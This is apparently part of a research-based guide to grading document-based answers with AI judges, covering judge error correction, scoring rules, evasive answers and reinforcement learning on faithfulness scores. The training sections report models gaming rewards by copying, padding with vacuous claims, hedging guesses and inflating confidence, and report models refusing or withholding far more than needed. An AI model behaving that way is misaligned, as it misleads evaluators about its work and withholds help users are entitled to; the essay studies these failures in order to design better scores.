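In the first FACTS test, GPT-4o had a false pass rate of 0.323 and a false alarm rate of 0.172. If it passes 80% of a new set of answers, the estimated share of faithful answers is (0.80 − 0.323) / (1 − 0.172 − 0.323), or 0.477 / 0.505, which is about 0.94. As a check, if 944 of 1,000 answers are faithful, the judge passes about 782 of those and about 18 of the 56 unfaithful ones, for a total of 800.

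With these error rates, the judge's figure is too low when more than about 65% of the answers are faithful and too high when fewer are. Even if every answer in a set is faithful, the judge would pass only 82.8% of them. If it passes 90% of a new set, the correction formula gives a faithful share above 100%, which is a strong sign that the error rates no longer apply.

The estimate of 0.94 is also less precise than it looks. Dividing by 0.505 roughly doubles any error in the observed rate, and the judge's error rates are also estimates. If those rates came from 340 faithful and 60 unfaithful answers, and the judge then graded 1,000 new answers, the method Lee and colleagues recommend would give a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.

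If people labelled 400 of the new answers instead, they could estimate a true rate of 0.94 to within about two percentage points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a test based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one made directly from the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore most useful when new answers keep arriving and nobody can label a sample of each batch. It also can't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

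### When the error rates don't carry over

The formula allows the share of faithful answers to differ between the check set and the new answers. But it assumes that the judge wrongly rejects the same share of faithful answers in both sets, and wrongly accepts the same share of unfaithful ones. This assumption can fail if the new answers are of a different kind. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three judges looked for answers that had adopted a planted false claim. Of their 209 apparent false alarms, 176 were on answers that noted a conflict or declined to answer. A model that gives such answers more often would cause more of these false alarms, even if it was just as faithful.

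Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to judge errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points.

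Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them got the direction right but overestimated the difference. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − false alarm rate − false pass rate for each model, with an interval. This is the denominator of the correction formula, and any conclusion should be weaker if it is small or differs between the models.

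Hedged claims could break the assumption in the same way. The EMBER experiments described earlier showed that expressions of doubt can make a judge reject correct answers. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 15% of faithful answers without a hedge and 60% of those with one. If 5% of the faithful answers in the check set contain a hedge, the overall false alarm rate is about 17%, as in the example above. Now suppose the new answers come from a more cautious model, and 30% of its faithful answers contain a hedge. The false alarm rate rises to 28.5%. If 94% of the new answers are faithful, the judge will pass about 69% of them all, and the formula will estimate that only 73% are faithful.

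A judge that treats speculation as opinion passes more unfaithful answers as hedged guesses become more common, so the corrected faithfulness rate comes out too high.

One remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for answers with and without hedges, correct the result for each group, and then combine the results, weighted by group size. The groups have to be based on something a program can detect in a new answer, such as the word "may". The grader can't group new answers by whether a hedge came from the document or the model, because that is what the judge has to determine. The mix of copied hedges and hedged guesses can still change within a group, so people should label a few dozen new hedged answers whenever the model, its instructions or the type of document changes.

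## Turning verdicts into a score

Once every claim has a verdict, the grader has to combine the verdicts into a score that can be used to rank models or check whether an update has made one worse. The most common score is the share of an answer's claims that the document supports. For the grocer's six sentences, that share can be almost anything, depending on how the grader rules on the disputed ones. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

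| Ruling | Share supported | If every claim must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only close restatements (the 12 stores) | 1/6 = 0.17 | Fail |
| Accept derivations and correct statements of absence (the $40 million, no plans for new stores) | 3/6 = 0.50 | Fail |
| Leave the hedged guess about Indiana out of the count | 3/5 = 0.60 | Fail |
| Accept the outside fact about Ohio's population | 4/5 = 0.80 | Fail |
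| Miss the change from "may" to "will" in the claim about the distribution centre | 5/5 = 1.00 | Pass |

When the instruction is "use only the report", the right score is 0.50. A grader who gets 0.17 is reading too literally, and one who gets 0.60 or 0.80 has made exceptions the user didn't ask for. The perfect score also requires the judge to make a mistake.

Excluding the guess gives a higher score than counting it as unsupported, because there are fewer claims to divide by. Counting it as supported would give 4/6, or 0.67. So a published faithfulness score means little without the rules for grading hedges, outside facts and statements of absence.

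The last column shows the all-or-nothing rule, which FACTS Grounding uses. It gives the same result under four of the five rulings, but only because this answer has several faults. If the sentence about Indiana were the only doubtful one, the result would depend on how the grader treats hedges.

### Share, all-or-nothing or severity

Answer length affects the share of supported claims and the all-or-nothing rule very differently. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent.

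| Claims in the answer | Expected share supported | Chance that every claim is supported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |

An all-or-nothing score therefore favours a model that gives short answers over one that gives long answers, even if their individual claims are equally reliable. That can be reasonable, since a reader of a longer answer is more likely to meet something unsupported. But a longer answer also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims will fail about a third of 20-claim answers in which every claim is supported. The score is also the same for an answer with one fault as for an answer with ten, so a model that goes from ten faults per answer to one shows no improvement.

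The main weakness of the share is that adding safe sentences raises it without removing any faults. If someone added 24 sentences such as "The company sells groceries" and "The report covers 2025" to the grocer's answer, the share would rise from 3/6 to 27/30, or 0.90, but a supplier could still plan around a full warehouse in 2027. The padded answer would still fail under the all-or-nothing rule.

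Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could score over 80% when checked against an encyclopedia, while conveying almost no knowledge. A biography that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score. They propose filtering the claims before the check. When one claim entails another, the filter keeps only one of them, and it gives more weight to claims that don't follow from truisms such as "this person exists". A grader of document-based answers could use a similar filter, but only on claims that would earn credit, because an obvious or repeated claim can still be unsupported.

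A severity-weighted score gives larger penalties to faults that could do more harm. For example, a grader might assign three penalty points for a contradiction or a strengthened claim, two for hedged speculation and one for an outside fact. The grocer's answer would then have six penalty points, and padding would not change that total. Dividing the total by the number of claims would let padding dilute the penalty again.

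The weights can decide which answer wins. Suppose two answers have six claims each. One adds two outside facts and gets two penalty points, while the other strengthens a single claim and gets three, so the first does better. Ranked by share of supported claims, the second does better, with five of six supported against four of six. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A team grading one product is therefore better placed to set weights than a team running a public leaderboard. The product team should set them before it sees any results.

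Scores for many answers can be combined by averaging each answer's share of supported claims or by pooling all the claims. If one answer has one supported claim out of two and another has 18 out of 18, the average is 0.75. Pooling gives 19/20, or 0.95, because the long answer contributes 18 of the 20 claims. The average is usually better for a product in which each answer goes to a different reader.

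### Empty answers

An answer can get a perfect faithfulness score by avoiding the question. "The company grew in 2025" is a faithful but nearly useless answer to the question about the grocer. Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

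FACTS Grounding counters this with an eligibility check. Judge models decide whether each answer sufficiently addresses the user's request, and an ineligible answer counts as inaccurate even if it is faithful to the document. In the first version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges agreed. Jacovi and colleagues report that the check lowered scores by 1% to 5%. In their published averages, the drop ranged from 0.4 points for o1-preview to 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from first place to second.

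Evasive answers may have been more common than the small drop suggests. Jacovi and colleagues also tested the judges on 450 answers labelled for eligibility, and the published error rates appear to mean that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. If so, requiring all three to agree that an answer is ineligible would catch at most about a fifth of them. The researchers wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on faithfulness. That suits a leaderboard, but someone grading a real product probably needs a stricter check.

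One way to make the check stricter is to list the facts that a good answer must contain. Cheng and colleagues use such lists in the part of FACTS that covers questions about images, where an answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy scores, at 46.9% and 44.1%. Those scores alone don't show that Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% of answers, against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7%, against 58.8%).

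For the grocer, the list would include the 12 stores, the rise in revenue, the possible limit on the distribution centre and the lack of plans for new stores. Writing such a list for each question takes time, but it lets a grader see which facts an answer left out.

### Scores that punish withholding

A score can also err in the opposite direction by penalising an answer for admitting what the document leaves out. RAGAS did this when Mohammadi compared its scores with his own labels for 20 answers, and no cut-off could separate the five clean answers from the other 15. His own judge, whose instructions treat an admitted gap as correct, matched his labels on 19 of the 20.

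Mohammadi doesn't call this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. He objects to using RAGAS where the document is incomplete and withholding is right.

The effect is easy to see in a corrected version of the grocer's answer:

1. The company opened 12 stores in Ohio in 2025.
2. Its revenue rose by $40 million.
3. Its distribution centre may reach capacity in 2027.
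4. The report sets out no plans for new stores after 2025.

Every sentence is faithful, but a literal grader accepts only the ones about the stores and the distribution centre, so the answer scores 0.50. Deleting the sentence about missing plans raises the score to 0.67, and deleting the revenue figure as well raises it to 1.00, even though each deletion makes the answer less useful.

When an answer correctly says that the document doesn't contain some information, that statement should count as a supported claim. Otherwise, an answer that consists only of "The report doesn't say" would have no score, since there would be no claims to divide by. But the statement should earn credit only if the user asked about the missing information, to keep a model from padding its answer with "The report doesn't mention Michigan" and "The report doesn't mention Kentucky".

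### What a model would learn from the score

Developers use scores to choose between models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score wrongly favors some kind of answer, the model can learn to write more answers of that kind.

#### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests teach language models to guess. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

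When answers are graded against a document, even a lucky guess earns nothing if the judge notices that the document doesn't support it, so the value of guessing depends on how often the judge misses unsupported claims. Suppose the judge passes a third of them, and the user asks about plans that the report doesn't contain. A guess then earns 0.33 points on average, so the model does better by guessing if withholding earns nothing, but by admitting the gap if correct withholding earns a full point.

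Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for tests in which "I don't know" earns zero. The instructions state a confidence threshold, *t*, and each error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a guess has a probability *p* of earning the point, its average value is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a model loses nine points for an error, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% sure. With the lenient judge above, any penalty over half a point would make guessing worse than withholding. The penalty is most useful when a grader can't tell whether the model was right to withhold. A grader who has the document usually can tell, so it is simpler to give full credit for correct withholding and none for needless withholding.

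A buyer who looks only at overall accuracy may choose the model that guesses more. On the FACTS questions that models answer from memory, Cheng and colleagues found that o3 was right on 57.0% of all questions and GPT-5 on 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for o3, and it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3.

#### Training on the share of supported claims

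The most direct evidence comes from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker considered supported. For Qwen3.5-9B, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, and exact-match accuracy fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

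Copying pays because a copied sentence is almost always supported. Pham and colleagues write the reward as:

reward = *a* + *r* × (*c* − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, *c* is the share of copied sentences that are supported, and *r* is the share of all sentences that are copied. In one set of human-labelled answers, 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, a model that went from copying nothing to copying everything could raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 without getting any better at writing supported sentences of its own.

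Some users want exact quotations, so copying isn't a fault in itself, but here the score rose while the answers got worse. Simple fixes caused other problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying near its old level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%. With a penalty for copying, the model refused 65% of the questions, and two thirds of its sentences were vacuous, meaning that the checker would have accepted them given only the question.

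Pham and colleagues did better by giving credit only to sentences that were supported, not copied and not vacuous. They also scored each sentence separately, so a vacuous sentence couldn't earn credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves rose by 46%. But the method gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases a judge model preferred the original model's refusal.

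Studies that check answers against the web instead of a supplied document have found similar problems. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share by 24.7 points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Some of the facts in its answers had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of that 24.7-point gain.

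A relevance term has to be strong enough to affect the overall reward, though. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward whose relevance term contributed little. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, which were true but irrelevant. About two fifths of long responses contained filler for every method that gave answers of some length.

According to *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), training small models with a score based only on whether the final answer was correct made their reasoning less faithful, even when their answers were right. Rewarding faithful reasoning steps as well improved their results on questions with supplied texts.

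#### Training on all-or-nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared the two kinds of reward, again using evidence from the web. Their all-or-nothing reward gave an answer one point if a judge found no contradiction with the retrieved pages, and zero otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a model trained on the share of supported claims. The all-or-nothing model's score on a test of general helpfulness barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.9%, while the other model's fell to 42.2%.

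The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward mostly stopped making the claims it had been getting wrong. In biographies, its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model began to write very short, uninformative answers, so all-or-nothing rewards need an eligibility check as much as the share does.

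This reward would need changes to work for document-based answers. It penalised only contradictions, so "The company may expand into Indiana" would earn full marks as long as no retrieved page contradicted it.

#### Would exempting hedges teach a model to hedge its guesses?

It probably would, although none of these studies tested it on document-based answers. Suppose the grocer's answer said that the company "will expand into Indiana". With the other five sentences unchanged, the share of supported claims would be 3/6, or 0.50. Under a rule that exempts hedged guesses, changing "will" to "may" raises the score to 3/5, or 0.60. Deleting the sentence also gives 0.60, so the model gains nothing by leaving the guess out. If the reward also favours detailed answers, the version with the hedged guess gets the highest reward.

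The hedged guess should count as a claim. The answer then scores 0.50 with "may expand" and 0.60 without it.

The closest evidence is from Chen and colleagues, who gave full marks for both correct answers and explicit statements of uncertainty. Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer short factual questions. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. So the model learned to use wording that the reward did not penalize. That was mostly good, because "I don't know" adds no claim, but a model could just as easily learn to write "The company may expand into Indiana", which does.

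Rewarding correctness and honest confidence in the same score can fail. Liu and Wang rewarded a model both for correct claims and for confidence scores that matched how often its claims were right. About 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9, because as more of its claims became correct, high confidence on everything was the easiest way to earn the reward. They got better results by training confidence and correctness in separate stages.

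Liu and Wang's reward for correctness also subtracts a fixed penalty for each claim. With the penalty they chose, a correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. A higher penalty made the model too cautious and reduced how much it covered. The penalty discourages guesses, but the model can still earn 0.4 for each obvious truth it adds, so Liu and Wang also require the claims to be relevant.

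A severity-weighted score can penalize hedged guesses less than unhedged ones while still discouraging both. The unhedged guess about Indiana should lose the most points, the hedged guess fewer, and an answer that leaves the guess out none.

### What to report

A single score can't show whether a model invents facts, overstates what the document says, or refuses too often. Because these faults have different remedies, the grader should report each one separately, with its denominator. The last column shows the results for the original six-sentence answer.

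| Measure | Counted out of | Grocer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that address the question and have no unsupported claims | All answers | 0 of 1 |
| Contradictions | All claims | 0 of 6 |
| Strengthened claims | All claims | 1 of 6 |
| Unhedged extrapolations | All claims | 0 of 6 |
| Hedged speculation | All claims | 1 of 6 |
| Outside facts | All claims | 1 of 6 |
| Gaps filled with a guess | Requested items that the document leaves out | 1 of 1 |
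| Needless withholding | Requested items that the document covers | 0 of 3 |

The answer correctly says that the report doesn't mention any plans for new stores, but it also includes a guess about an expansion. The gap still counts as filled, because acknowledging it doesn't cancel the guess.

The last two rows are best read together, because a low rate of guesses may only reflect needless refusals, as it partly did for GPT-4o in the Korean financial tests. Mohammadi also counts safety and policy refusals separately. Counting them as withholding would make a model that refuses more often look more careful about its sources.

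If a ranking needs a single number, the first row is the best choice for document-based answers, because padding can't hide a fault and evasive answers don't pass. The average number of claims per answer should appear beside it, since longer answers have more chances to fail. Publishing the label for every claim also helps, because a reader who accepts outside facts could then recalculate the grocer's share as 4/6 without grading the answer again.
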